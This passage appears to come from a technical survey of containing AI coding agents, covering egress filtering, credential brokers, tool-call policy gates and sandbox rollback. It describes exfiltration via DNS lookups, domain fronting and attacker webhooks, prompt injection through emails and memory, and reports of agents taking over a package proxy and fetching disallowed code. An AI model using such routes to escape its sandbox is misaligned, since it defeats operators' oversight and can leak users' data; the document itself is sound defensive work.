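Filtering by domain name works even when addresses change, but it can still let data leak through name lookups. A program has to look up a site's address before connecting to it, and the lookup can carry data. For example, an agent could look up blue42.attacker.example, where "blue42" is a stolen password. Name servers pass the query along until it reaches the attacker's own server, so the attacker gets the password even if the filter then blocks the connection. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI of an agent that reached an outside chatbot through name lookups.

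Ghosh's sandbox can't make name lookups. The proxy makes them on the host, and it looks up an unlisted name only after a person has approved the connection. It then connects to the same address it checked, because otherwise the owner of a permitted name could supply a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lets agents contact the cluster's name server, so an operator who follows that design also needs the name server to refuse unlisted names.

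Encryption limits what a name filter can check. A program asks the proxy for a tunnel to a named host, and normally repeats the name in readable form as the encrypted connection begins. After that, the proxy can measure only how much data passes and when. A program can therefore get around the filter by *domain fronting*, which means giving the proxy the name of a permitted site and putting a different name inside the encrypted request. This can work when one hosting company serves both sites. The proxy built into Anthropic's sandbox checks only the name that the program supplies. Ghosh's proxy also requires the two readable names to match, but it can't compare them with the name inside the request unless it decrypts the request.

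An inspecting proxy decrypts the sandbox's traffic and checks each request against its rules. The operator installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real site. The proxy encrypts each permitted request again before sending it to the destination. Because it can read the requests, it can allow downloads but block uploads, or allow access to one repository and block the others. The drawbacks are that the operator has to manage certificates and that the proxy can read every password that passes through it.

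| Control | What it can check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing, because no traffic leaves | Only what the operator carries out, such as the finished work |
| Address and port | Numeric destination and type of connection | Traffic to other sites at a permitted address |
| Domain name | The name a program asks for | Data in name lookups, unless the proxy makes them; anything inside an encrypted tunnel to a permitted site |
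| Inspecting proxy | The whole request and reply | Data that the agent has disguised; harmful requests that look normal |

### What an allowlist grants

An *allowlist* is a list of the only destinations an agent may reach. Each entry gives the agent access to every function the destination offers, unless a proxy filters requests by function. For example, an operator who allows GitHub so that an agent can download code also allows the agent to upload files and post public comments.

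*Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for agents in healthcare, overlooks this. Its operations agents may contact only the model's API, Telegram's API and Slack's host for *webhooks* (links that accept automated messages). The paper claims that this stops agents from reaching arbitrary webhooks, whatever instructions they receive. But Slack uses the same host for other customers' webhooks, so an attacker could plant an instruction that contains a webhook for their own Slack workspace, and a filter on hostnames would let the message through. The attack on Cowork exploited a similar gap, using the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. An inspecting proxy can close both gaps by refusing any request with a key or webhook that doesn't belong to the operator.

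Some services also forward requests to other servers. The public proxy for Go packages fetches code on the caller's behalf, and Ghosh warns that it can relay data out of the sandbox. An agent could, for example, ask the proxy for a package on an attacker's server and hide data in the package's name. DeepSeek's agents used Go proxies to bring in code from GitHub that the task designers had not meant them to use.

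Many companies run their own package proxy, which downloads packages from public registries, keeps copies, and serves them to sandboxes without internet access. The proxy lets the company screen packages, but it also puts a complicated program with user accounts and an internet connection within the agent's reach. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that an agent that takes over a destination on its allowlist can reach whatever that destination can reach. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over such a proxy on their way to Hugging Face. OpenAI has since concluded that denying agents direct internet access is not enough when they can exploit shared services that connect to the internet.

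Jason Keirstead, LangGuard AI's technology chief, told The Stack that access to the proxy was "entirely unnecessary". That may be true of an evaluation, because its designers can install every package beforehand. An agent that upgrades libraries has more reason to need a proxy, since a new version may depend on other packages that nobody has listed.

For proxies that have to stay, GitLab recommends four precautions:

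- **Close unused functions.** A program that installs packages only downloads files. It has no reason to call the administration interface or the function that renews access tokens, which OpenAI's agents abused.
- **Restrict the proxy's own connections.** If it can contact only the registries it serves, an agent that takes it over gains much less.
- **Watch for unusual traffic.** Package downloads are monotonous, so long connections, bulk transfers outward and repeated requests for missing packages stand out.
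- **Treat the service as exposed.** If untrusted code can contact an internal service, the operator should protect that service as if it faced the internet.

Restricting the proxy's connections seems the most valuable of these measures, because it limits the damage even when nobody notices the attack. Monitoring is weaker against an agent that leaks a few characters in each of many ordinary requests. OpenAI now allows its high-risk workloads to use only a cached internet service, and restricts their connections with controls in both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster.

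### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

What an agent can do at a permitted service depends largely on its credentials, which are often stored in ordinary files. The audit in *Caging the Agents* found 12 API keys in a shell startup file, where any command the agent ran could read them.

The simplest improvement is to give the agent a less powerful token. A *scoped* token permits only certain actions on certain resources, such as reading one repository. A short-lived token expires after minutes or hours. Both limit what a thief can do, and a narrow scope also limits the damage from the agent's own mistakes. agentgateway (2026), a project that makes proxies for agents, objects that a temporary token in the agent's memory is still a reusable secret. The objection is sound, even though the project has an interest in the alternative it recommends, because an automated attack may need only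 seconds.

That alternative is a *credential broker*, a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the secret to each request as it leaves. In Ghosh's version, the sandbox receives a placeholder, a random string that grants no access by itself. When a program in the sandbox sends a request to GitHub, it puts the placeholder where the token would normally go. The broker decrypts the request and checks that the operator has registered the token for that exact host. It then replaces the placeholder with the token, encrypts the request again and forwards it. If the service repeats the token in its reply, the broker removes it.

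If the broker replaced the placeholder everywhere, an agent could post a public comment containing the placeholder, and the broker would publish the real token. Ghosh's broker therefore replaces it in only one header of a web request, by default the one that carries login details, and blocks requests with the placeholder anywhere else.

Docker's sandbox product can take secrets from a password manager on the host and give the sandbox only a placeholder. TRM Labs, a blockchain-analysis company, reports adding a broker without moving its secrets from their existing store. When several agents share a host, the broker must also identify which one is making a request. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives every sandbox a random token for contacting its own proxy, so that one agent can't use another's permissions.

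A broker can also help with complete mediation. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that fills in the secret only after authorizing the tool call, so if an agent finds a tool that bypasses the gateway, that tool has no secret to use.

Hiding a secret does not prevent the agent from misusing it, however. The broker adds the same valid token whether the agent asks GitHub to open a pull request or delete a branch. The agent can't use the token elsewhere, but during the job it can do everything the token permits, so the operator still needs to give the token narrow scopes. The broker is also a single service that holds many secrets and that agents can contact, which makes GitLab's precautions especially important for it.

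### An allowlist for the library upgrade

Suppose the library in the example job is a Python package and the agent is Claude Code. The operator might grant this access:

| Purpose | Permitted destination | Credential and scope | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the model | api.anthropic.com | API key with a spending limit, which the broker adds | Wasted money |
| Download packages | pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, downloads only | None | A malicious package; small leaks in the names requested |
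| Change the staging database | A database tool outside the sandbox | Account that can change tables only in the staging database, for one hour | Deleting the wrong column |
| Email the team | An email tool outside the sandbox | Permission to send only to the team's address | A misleading message; private data sent to colleagues |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code also needs two sign-in addresses, but a run that uses an API key can leave them out. GitHub isn't on the list because the agent's edits can leave the sandbox as a *patch*, a file that describes the changes. Ghosh's system returns work this way and requires explicit consent before a patch can change certain files that affect later runs, such as the instructions for a project's automated tests.

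The database and email tools run outside the sandbox partly because a broker like Ghosh's inserts secrets into web requests, while databases and mail servers often use other protocols. One solution in Anthropic's deployment guide is a custom tool. The agent calls the tool, and a service outside the sandbox holds the password and makes the connection.

This list prevents several of the harms in the original job. A badly configured test can't charge a real card, because the payment company isn't on the list. A hostile install script can't connect directly to its author's server, although it could still try to hide data in requests to the package registry.

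The operator can reduce the risk further by granting each permission only when the job reaches the step that needs it. The agent needs the package hosts only for the download, so the operator can block access to them before the tests run the new version's code. The operator can withhold the database account until the tests have finished. Since the tests may leave hostile processes behind, the agent should then continue in a fresh sandbox.

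Even so, the agent can delete the wrong column. The job requires it to remove an old column, so its account must have permission to delete columns, and that permission covers other columns too. The operator could restrict the account to a single table, but the agent could still delete the wrong column in that table.

### What the restrictions cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much such restrictions hinder coding agents. They ran 12 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with and without a strict security policy. The policy allowed access to 205 developer domains and the agent maker's service, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The official solutions to 36 tasks need something from the network, but the researchers deliberately added no domains for them. The network limits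 alone made only one task impossible. For the others, a permitted host had an equivalent file, such as R packages from the conda-forge collection instead of R's own archive.

On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the average success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent. The network limits probably account for only a small part of this drop, because a milder policy that removed administrator rights but left the network open reduced the rate to 66.9 percent. But a list of 205 domains is permissive, and the short list for the library upgrade would block much more work. The study also did not measure how well the policy prevented harm.

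The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. Network refusals made up 90.5 percent of all blocked actions, and runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5. In two tasks studied closely with one agent, the median cost of a run roughly tripled, almost always because the agent built a substitute for something it couldn't get. This persistence makes monitoring harder. About a third of the runs with complete records under the strict policy included a blocked action, although the tasks were ordinary benchmark work, so a security team that investigated every refusal would waste much of its time.

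Web research is the hardest job to restrict with an allowlist, because nobody knows beforehand which pages will be useful. Reading a page can also leak data, because the requested address can contain a message. Some systems therefore ask a person about new sites. Ghosh's proxy holds the connection for up to two minutes while someone on the host decides. That person may recognize a suspicious site name but can't tell from it what the agent will send. An operator can instead give research to a separate agent with no private files or credentials. This protects them, but instructions planted in a page can still end up in the research agent's report.

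Debugging can require more access to the operator's own systems. If the upgraded library fails only on the staging server, the agent may need that server's logs, which can contain customers' data. The agent's email tool, which could previously send the team little that was private, could then spread that data to everyone on the team. Each exception can widen the blast radius by making an older permission more dangerous, so the operator has to judge it together with everything else the agent can already reach.

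## Checking each tool call before it runs

Even a database account limited to a single table lets the agent delete the wrong column in that table. A sandbox that permits outgoing mail can't stop the agent from misusing it, as Tallam and Miller point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). Wanted and unwanted emails use the same connection and password, and differ only in their recipients and content.

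Some engineers therefore want a program, called a *policy gate*, to check each tool call against written rules after the agent has filled in the details and before the call takes effect. Ordinary software can do this because each call has a name and a fixed set of arguments. The model can propose a call but can't rewrite the rules or override the gate's decision.

That last claim depends on where the gate runs. Zou and colleagues observe that many products for governing agents, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, run in the same process as the agent they govern. Code that takes over the process can then change the gate. Zou and colleagues argue for a gate outside the agent's process that no call can bypass.

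### One call through a policy gate

For the library upgrade, the operator might give the agent five narrow tools and these rules:

| Tool | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `install_package` | The package is examplelib, version 3.0 | Allow |
| `run_tests` | None | Allow |
| `add_column` | The table is "orders" in the staging database | Allow |
| `drop_column` | The column is "old_status" in that table | Ask the user |
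| `send_email` | The only recipient is the team's address | Allow |
| Anything else | | Refuse |

Suppose the agent asks to email the team. The gate first parses the request into a tool name and arguments in a standard form, so that two ways of writing the same request get the same decision. It then establishes which agent is calling and for which task. It can't rely on the model's own statement about this, so in *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) a trusted gateway adds the caller's identity and the session. Next, the gate looks up the rule for `send_email`, compares the recipient with the permitted address, and allows the call. If the agent had asked to drop a different column, no rule would have matched and the gate would have refused.

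The gate can also alter a call, for example by saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. An agent can also continue its task after a refusal. When SecureClaw blocks an action, it returns a standard message that may suggest a safe alternative, such as a draft for the user to confirm. In a sample of 50 tasks under attack, these messages raised the completion rate from 70 to 86 percent without letting any attack succeed.

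An agent might still change an email's recipient after the request is approved but before it is sent. SecureClaw prevents this by computing a short code from the complete request and a secret key, and tying the approval to that code. A separate program, the *executor*, computes the code again before it acts. It refuses the request if the codes differ, or if the approval is too old or has already been used. Only the executor can call the email service. In Ma and Schmid's tests, it refused all 25 forged, altered or repeated requests and accepted all four legitimate ones. Checking a request against the policy took about 15 milliseconds, while they assume a model takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to reply.

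The example policy protects the other columns in the table, which the database account alone could not do. But it lets the tests run code that nobody has read, and it checks the email's recipient but not its text.

### Progent: permissions for tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) introduces a language for rules of this kind. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a number below a limit or an address that matches a pattern. When a call arrives, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks those that forbid it first, so a prohibition always overrides a permission. If no rule applies, it blocks the call. A rule also specifies what to do after a refusal: stop the agent, ask the user, or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

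Writing rules in advance is difficult when the agent discovers its task along the way. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the chores listed in an email from Alice. At first the agent needs permission only to search for that email. The chores turn out to be summarizing the user's recent messages and posting the summary on Slack, which requires three more tools. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Alice's chores and the attacker's instruction both reach the agent as text in an email, and both require a new permission.

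Progent has a language model write the initial rules from the user's request and propose changes during the job. Because an attacker may manipulate this model too, a *solver*, a program that can prove logical statements, compares the new rules with the old ones. Progent automatically replaces policy P with a new policy P′ only if P′ allows no calls that P blocks. Formally, this means A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. Any other change needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property *monotonic confinement*, since the agent's permissions can't expand without approval.

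In the example, adding the three tools needs approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, Progent automatically restricts Slack messages to that name. If the planted instruction then leads the model to propose a rule for forwarding mail, the solver detects that the rule adds a permission, and the approver can reject the rule.

The guarantee doesn't cover harm within the permissions the agent already has. Between the approval and the restriction, the agent could message anyone on Slack. A false reply then could presumably lead the model to restrict messages to the attacker's name, and the solver would accept the change because it removes permissions. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need no extra permission, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product.

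With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the results of tool calls. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many tasks as without Progent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped these attacks as well.

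### IsolateGPT: separating applications

Rules for individual tools don't stop one tool from influencing how the model uses another. Runtimes commonly load the descriptions of all installed applications into the same memory, and the model passes information freely between the applications. A malicious calendar application could therefore return text that changes what the model does with the email application. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context, which is like an operating system letting every program write to the others' memory.

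*IsolateGPT* (2024) describes a system that runs third-party applications isolated from one another. According to Shi and colleagues, the system also asks the user to confirm potentially dangerous operations, including irreversible actions and communication between applications. In the library upgrade, the database tool could then read customers' records without exposing them to the email tool. Moving a record from one tool to the other would be a separate step, which the user could refuse.

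*IsolateGPT* reports protection against many security and privacy problems without loss of functionality. This seems most plausible for applications that rarely need each other's data. In the library upgrade, the email is supposed to report what happened to the database, so the user would have to approve that exchange, and the data exchanged could include a planted instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that protecting each agent individually doesn't guarantee protection for a group, because one agent's untrusted data can reach another as a trusted request.

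### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, aims to prevent untrusted text from choosing an action. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how it works. A planning model sees the user's request but never the untrusted text that tools return. It writes the whole job in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it. An *interpreter* then runs the program, makes the tool calls, and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.

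Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting. The planner's program reads a chat channel, has the other model find Bob's email address there, and sends a message to that address. If an attacker has posted an instruction to delete files, no files are deleted, because the program has no step that does so. But the attacker could post a false address for Bob, and the program would use it. CaMeL therefore also checks the labels before each call. If a rule allows messages only to trusted recipients, CaMeL blocks this one, even if the address is correct, because the address came from a chat channel.

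This can be awkward in the library upgrade, where the agent might learn which column is obsolete from the new version's release notes, which come from outside the company. The planner can write a program that takes the column's name from the notes and deletes that column, but a rule that requires a trusted name would block the deletion. CaMeL accepts the name if the user gives it in the original request. This is safer, but it means the user does part of the agent's work.

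Labels are more useful for the email. Customers' records can carry a list of who may see them, and any text the program derives from them inherits that list. If the team isn't on the list, CaMeL can refuse to send the text even though the team's address is permitted, which the example policy could not do.

Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw keeps private data away from the model. Its gateway stores each protected document and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. The executor inserts the document only when it carries out an approved action. Across 496 attack scenarios, the share with a leak fell from 94 to 3 percent. The summary still reveals something about the document, and the gateway protects only data that someone has correctly marked as private.

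*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a simpler arrangement, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted and each step receives only the tools it needs. While the agent is adding up costs, for example, it has a calculator but no way to send email. A later step that sends email can still include an attacker's text, because nothing tracks where the text came from.

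Untrusted text can also pass as trusted if its label disappears when a job ends. Zou and colleagues describe an agent that reviews proposed code changes and reads a comment containing a planted instruction. The agent's summary goes into long-term memory, and another agent later retrieves it as trusted information and releases malicious code. Their system, AgentKernel, is meant to keep labels on stored memories so that this text stays untrusted. The paper's stated contributions are a design and a security analysis, with no measurements of attacks.

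### How much useful work the checks block

A defense should be judged on both how often attacks succeed and how often agents finish their tasks, because a gate that refused every tool call would stop every attack. The table compares results with and without each defense. The last row comes from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which tested defenses on newly generated attacks.

| Defense | Test | Successful attacks, without → with | Completed tasks, without → with |
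|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues: AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| SecureClaw | Ma and Schmid: AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% |
| CaMeL | Nikolaou and colleagues: AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 51% with CaMeL |
| CaMeL on each agent | Peters-Gill and colleagues: average of five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower, on a separate benchmark |
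| CaMeL | *The Devil is in the Context*: new attacks | 17.5% → 2.5% | 27.5% with CaMeL |

Ma and Schmid tested their own system, and they used a small, old model. Estimates for CaMeL vary widely. Tallam and Miller cite a 67 percent completion rate on AgentDojo, reported by CaMeL's developers, which is well above both rates in the table. The choice of model and tasks may explain much of the difference.

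Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, under both CaMeL and their extension of it, which helps separate the causes of failure. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. Both systems blocked 17 for breaking a security rule, and 22 failed under both because the planner's program didn't do what the user wanted. A planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before it receives any, and it can't change the plan when the output is unexpected.

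Better planners should reduce this loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's rules about data, so they measured mainly the loss from fixing the plan in advance. That loss averaged 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The loss from the rules themselves will probably shrink more slowly, because even a perfect planner would have to get Bob's address from a source trusted under the rules.

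For recent models, the main argument for a gate is that it doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack, though old benchmarks can't show how much this helps. Without any defense, none of the 949 attacks in the same study succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 36.1 percent succeeded against GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and in a large study, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

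### Shell commands and the code they start

A gate works well when a tool's arguments describe what the tool will do, but the text of a shell command often doesn't show what the command will do. The example policy avoids this problem by offering no shell, but many coding agents would be nearly useless without one. The policy still has the problem with `run_tests`, which has no arguments to check and runs whatever code the new library contains. Zou and colleagues note that checking a tool's arguments can't control what the programs started by that tool do next.

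The proposed solution is to turn each permission into limits on system calls and to monitor every process that the tool starts. If the tests may write only to the project folder, the kernel would stop them from writing elsewhere, no matter how many other programs they go through to do it. This amounts to an operating-system sandbox whose restrictions change with each tool call.

The operator can also prevent the shell from causing important effects directly. For example, if the email tool runs outside the sandbox, a script that the agent writes can't send mail by itself. The agent can then run almost any command inside its sandbox, and the gate has to check only the calls that affect something outside. This seems the most practical approach for coding agents, because most of their commands only read files, edit them or run tests.

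Checking tool calls requires complete mediation, which means that every route to the outside must pass through the check. Routes that bypass it are easy to overlook. For instance, Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its outside tools, without changes to the agent's code. But the proxy doesn't intercept calls to the agent's built-in tools. Developers can cover those by adding Progent to the agent itself.

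### Writing the rules

The example policy is short because it covers one job with five tools. A large company may have hundreds of interfaces that agents can call. Tallam and Miller expect the rules for these interfaces to become inconsistent and repetitive, with nobody able to audit them all. They recommend a common rule language and reusable parts, such as a single rule against sharing files outside the company.

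Progent's use of a language model saves much of this labor. In the AgentDojo test, the initial rules reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 2.5 percent before any updates. An organization can add fixed rules that the model can't override, such as a ban on sending customer data abroad. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write by hand. The paper also points out that planted text may cause an update to loosen the rules. Progent's approval step catches this only if the approver recognizes the loosening.

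Rules can also be too broad. In Ma and Schmid's AgentDojo test, four attacks succeeded against SecureClaw. The gate enforced its rules correctly each time, but the policy permitted all four actions. Three involved the wrong person or missing context, and one changed the wrong object.

Some requirements apply to a whole job and can't be written as a rule about one call. The operator of the library upgrade might want the agent to drop the old column only after the tests pass, and to always email the team before it finishes. A gate that records earlier calls could enforce the first requirement. It couldn't enforce the second in the same way, because an agent that never sends the email makes no call for the gate to block.

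CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks such requirements before the job starts. It converts the planner's program into a model of every path the program could take, and another program searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner receives that path and tries to repair its program. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for responding to a security incident, such as one that isolates a computer without approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose requirements that are hard to express for single calls, so the result is only weak evidence of how often such requirements matter in practice.

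### People who approve by habit

Operators will want a person to decide on some actions rather than trust any rule. Tallam and Miller propose asking for approval only for riskier actions, so that people don't approve prompts by habit. An agent could read open data after a basic check. Changes in the user's own environment would need a quick confirmation if they depended on untrusted data, and irreversible or external actions would need stronger approval. They cite general research on security warnings as evidence of the habit, but offer no measurements of people supervising agents.

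Progent's tests on AgentDojo provide some indirect evidence of how much damage careless approval does. Only 6 percent of the changes to its rules added permissions and therefore needed approval. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each of these additions, no attacks succeeded. When the system approved every addition automatically, imitating a user who never reads the prompts, 1.0 percent succeeded. Careless approval did little damage in this test because the initial rules and the model that updated them had already stopped most attacks. An attacker who targeted the approval step might succeed more often. The test also didn't measure how closely ordinary users read approval prompts after seeing many of them.

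For unattended runs, an operator can configure Progent to refuse all additions. This was the most secure of the fully automatic settings, but an agent that discovers it needs another tool can't get one.

When a person must approve a call, the prompt should show the exact action. Each SecureClaw approval covers one complete request, so permission to drop "old_status" can't be reused to drop another column. Under the example policy, the user sees only one prompt during the upgrade, and it names the table and column. Even if the user reads it carefully and approves the intended deletion, a monthly report may still need that column.

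## Making actions reversible

Neither the rules nor the approval prompt could save that column, because nobody involved in the upgrade knew about the monthly report. They will find out when the report fails. If someone can restore the column then, the mistake will take about an hour to fix, but otherwise the data is lost.

Some engineers therefore expect agents to make mistakes that nobody foresaw, and focus on making them easy to undo. Undoing an action only requires someone to recognize the harm afterwards, which is often much easier than writing a rule that describes the action in advance. For example, nobody can list every way a library upgrade might break a project, but a failing test shows that a particular upgrade did. So the agent works on a copy, which replaces the original only if it passes a check by a person or program. The agent also needs fewer approval prompts, since a wrong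 command on a copy does little harm.

A *checkpoint* is a saved state of a sandbox, and a *rollback* returns the sandbox to that state. A rollback can't undo effects that have already left the sandbox, so both depend on isolation. They also depend on the check used to decide whether to roll back, because an agent's work can be wrong and still pass every test.

### Restoring files and memory together

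The simplest checkpoint is a full copy of the project folder, but large projects take a long time to copy. *Copy-on-write* avoids most of this work by sharing the original files and copying only what changes. Linux can do this with a stack of layers (an *overlay* file system), in which only the top layer is writable. When a program edits a file from a lower layer, the kernel copies the file to the top layer and changes the copy. Discarding the top layer undoes every edit.

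Running programs also have state in memory, such as loaded libraries, open files and half-finished calculations. A memory snapshot saves this state so that a program can continue from the same point. Copy-on-write works for memory too. When Linux *forks* a process, the new process shares the original's memory, and Linux copies a part of it only when either process changes that part.

Restoring only the files or only the memory can leave the sandbox in a state that never existed. Suppose the agent keeps a Python session open during the library upgrade. It saves a copy of the files, installs version 3.0, loads it in the session, and then rolls back the files because a test failed. The disk now holds the old version, but the session still has 3.0 in memory. The next test may mix the two versions and fail for a reason unrelated to the project's code. If the agent restored only the session, old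 code in memory would run against new files on disk.

According to *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), two well-known open-source coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset a project's files with the version-control program Git but don't save running processes. To recover the lost state, the agent would have to repeat every earlier command.

A rollback can also leave the agent's records inconsistent with its files. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Hermes and Cline, which save project files separately from the conversation. In 489 of 694 runs, a rollback combined parts saved at different moments. For example, an agent might keep a record that the tests passed while its files return to a version from before the fix. E2B, which saves a sandbox's files and memory in one snapshot, had no such mismatch in 347 runs.

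### How DeltaBox saves and restores a sandbox

DeltaBox is a sandbox for agents that try several solutions and often return to an earlier point. Its developers, Dong and colleagues, found that one step of such a search changes on average 12.2 percent of the process's memory and about 0.005 percent of its files. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes.

DeltaBox starts a checkpoint when the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's reply. The process that carries out the agent's actions forks, and DeltaBox freezes the new copy as a template. It also makes the top layer of files read-only and adds an empty layer above it. Linux normally fixes the stack of layers when it opens the file system, so DeltaBox extends the Linux overlay module to switch layers while programs keep their files open. In the background, the tool CRIU writes the changes in memory to a file, in case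 DeltaBox later has to discard the template to free memory.

To roll back, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches back to the checkpoint's layers, and forks the template. The restored process receives no commands until its files and memory are ready. A separate process holds the connections to the language model, because a forked copy of a live connection would not work properly.

The researchers compared DeltaBox with five alternatives on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The tasks came from four kinds of project: the web framework Django, which has a large process; the mathematics library SymPy, where the agent mostly reads; several scientific libraries; and small tools. Each search had 30 rounds, with about 26 checkpoints and 28 rollbacks. The table shows average times.

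| Method | Checkpoint | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then repeat earlier commands | 313 ms, once per search | 14.2 s |
| Firecracker snapshots of memory changes, with copy-on-write disks | 648 ms | 2.57 s |
| CRIU, with separate file snapshots | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

DeltaBox's checkpoint doesn't delay the agent, because it finishes while the agent is waiting for the model. If the template is gone, a rollback from CRIU's file takes 9.29 milliseconds. In replays of 12 whole searches, DeltaBox added 1 to 2 percent to the model and tool time, while E2B added 64 to 86 percent and CubeSandbox added 74 to 104 percent.

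DeltaBox is faster partly because it restores only processes and files inside a virtual machine that keeps running, whereas E2B and CubeSandbox restore the whole machine. Different branches of a search share that running machine's kernel. DeltaBox also doesn't save files outside the task's project folder, so if the agent installs the new library elsewhere, the library remains after the rollback. Frozen templates take up memory too. Without a limit, memory use grew to 4.7 times its initial level within 28 checkpoints.

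A search that rolls back 28 times benefits from millisecond rollbacks. The library upgrade needs only a few checkpoints, so even E2B's one-second delay would hardly matter. Besides recovering from mistakes, the agent can use DeltaBox to save a checkpoint, run the tests, record the result, and then roll back to remove the temporary files the tests leave in the project.

### Whether a checkpoint is worth the delay

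*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, December 2025) describes a simpler design that treats each command as a *transaction*, a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. The prototype has a list of read-only commands, which it runs directly, and a list of destructive commands, which it blocks. Before running any other command, it copies the project folder. If the command reports an error, the prototype restores the copy. Otherwise, it keeps the changes and deletes the copy. It does not save process memory.

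Yan tested ten scenarios, five with valid commands and five with errors or destructive commands. The prototype rolled back all 20 attempts that failed partway, kept all 20 valid changes, and blocked all 20 prohibited commands. The agent used a tiny model, with about 26 million parameters, so these perfect scores mostly confirm that the prototype follows its own rules. They are weak evidence of how it would handle a capable agent that looks for a command missing from the lists.

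The paper gives the overhead as 14.5 percent, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. The percentage doesn't match the times reported for the test command, a package installation, which took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39 percent. The 1.8 seconds is the more useful figure because most of it is spent copying a 250-megabyte project, however long the command takes.

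Yan argues that this delay is clearly justified because an agent could bring down a production database, with a recovery cost that is "essentially infinite" by comparison. But an infinite loss would justify any delay, including an hour per command, so the argument needs actual numbers. Let *c* be the delay per command, *p* the probability that a command does damage, *r* the share of that damage that the rollback repairs, and *L* the time needed to repair it by other means. The checkpoint saves time on average if

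*c* < *p* × *r* × *L*.

The table applies this to a delay of 1.82 seconds. The repair times are only illustrations.

| Repair time without a checkpoint | Share of damage the rollback repairs | How often commands must do damage to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | All | 1 in 330 |
| 10 minutes | One tenth | 1 in 33 |
| 8 hours | All | 1 in 16,000 |
| 8 hours | One tenth | 1 in 1,600 |
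| Any, for a production database outside the sandbox | None | Never |

The last row undermines the paper's example. A copy of the project folder can't restore a database on another machine, so *r* is zero and the size of the loss doesn't matter. Yan acknowledges elsewhere that file snapshots can't undo requests to outside services.

The argument is much better for local damage, but *r* probably matters more than the delay. The prototype rolls back only if a command reports an error, and a command that deletes the wrong files usually reports success. Keeping the copy until the whole job has passed its tests would catch more of these mistakes, though it would use some disk space. Faster checkpoints also help. At DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds, even without hiding the delay, a checkpoint would be justified if one command in 55,000 did damage that took ten minutes to repair. Operators have little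 reason to skip checkpoints this fast for local files, and the remaining difficulty is noticing the damage in time to roll it back.

### Holding back or offsetting effects outside the sandbox

Rolling back the agent's machine doesn't undo changes on other machines. After a rollback, DeltaBox can repeat harmless requests such as package downloads, but Dong and colleagues state that database writes and similar changes need cooperation from outside the sandbox.

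One solution is to *stage* the effect. When the agent asks to send an email, the runtime stores the request and reports that the email is queued. It sends the email only at the *commit*, when the job's changes become final. If the job fails before then, the runtime deletes the request. Staging works only if the agent can continue without the result. For example, an agent that emails a colleague a question can't use the answer until the email has been sent.

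When the agent needs the result immediately, the runtime can carry out the action and prepare a compensating action in case the job fails. For example, it can book a hotel room so that the agent gets a confirmation number, then cancel the booking later if necessary. But the hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and it may have turned away another guest in the meantime.

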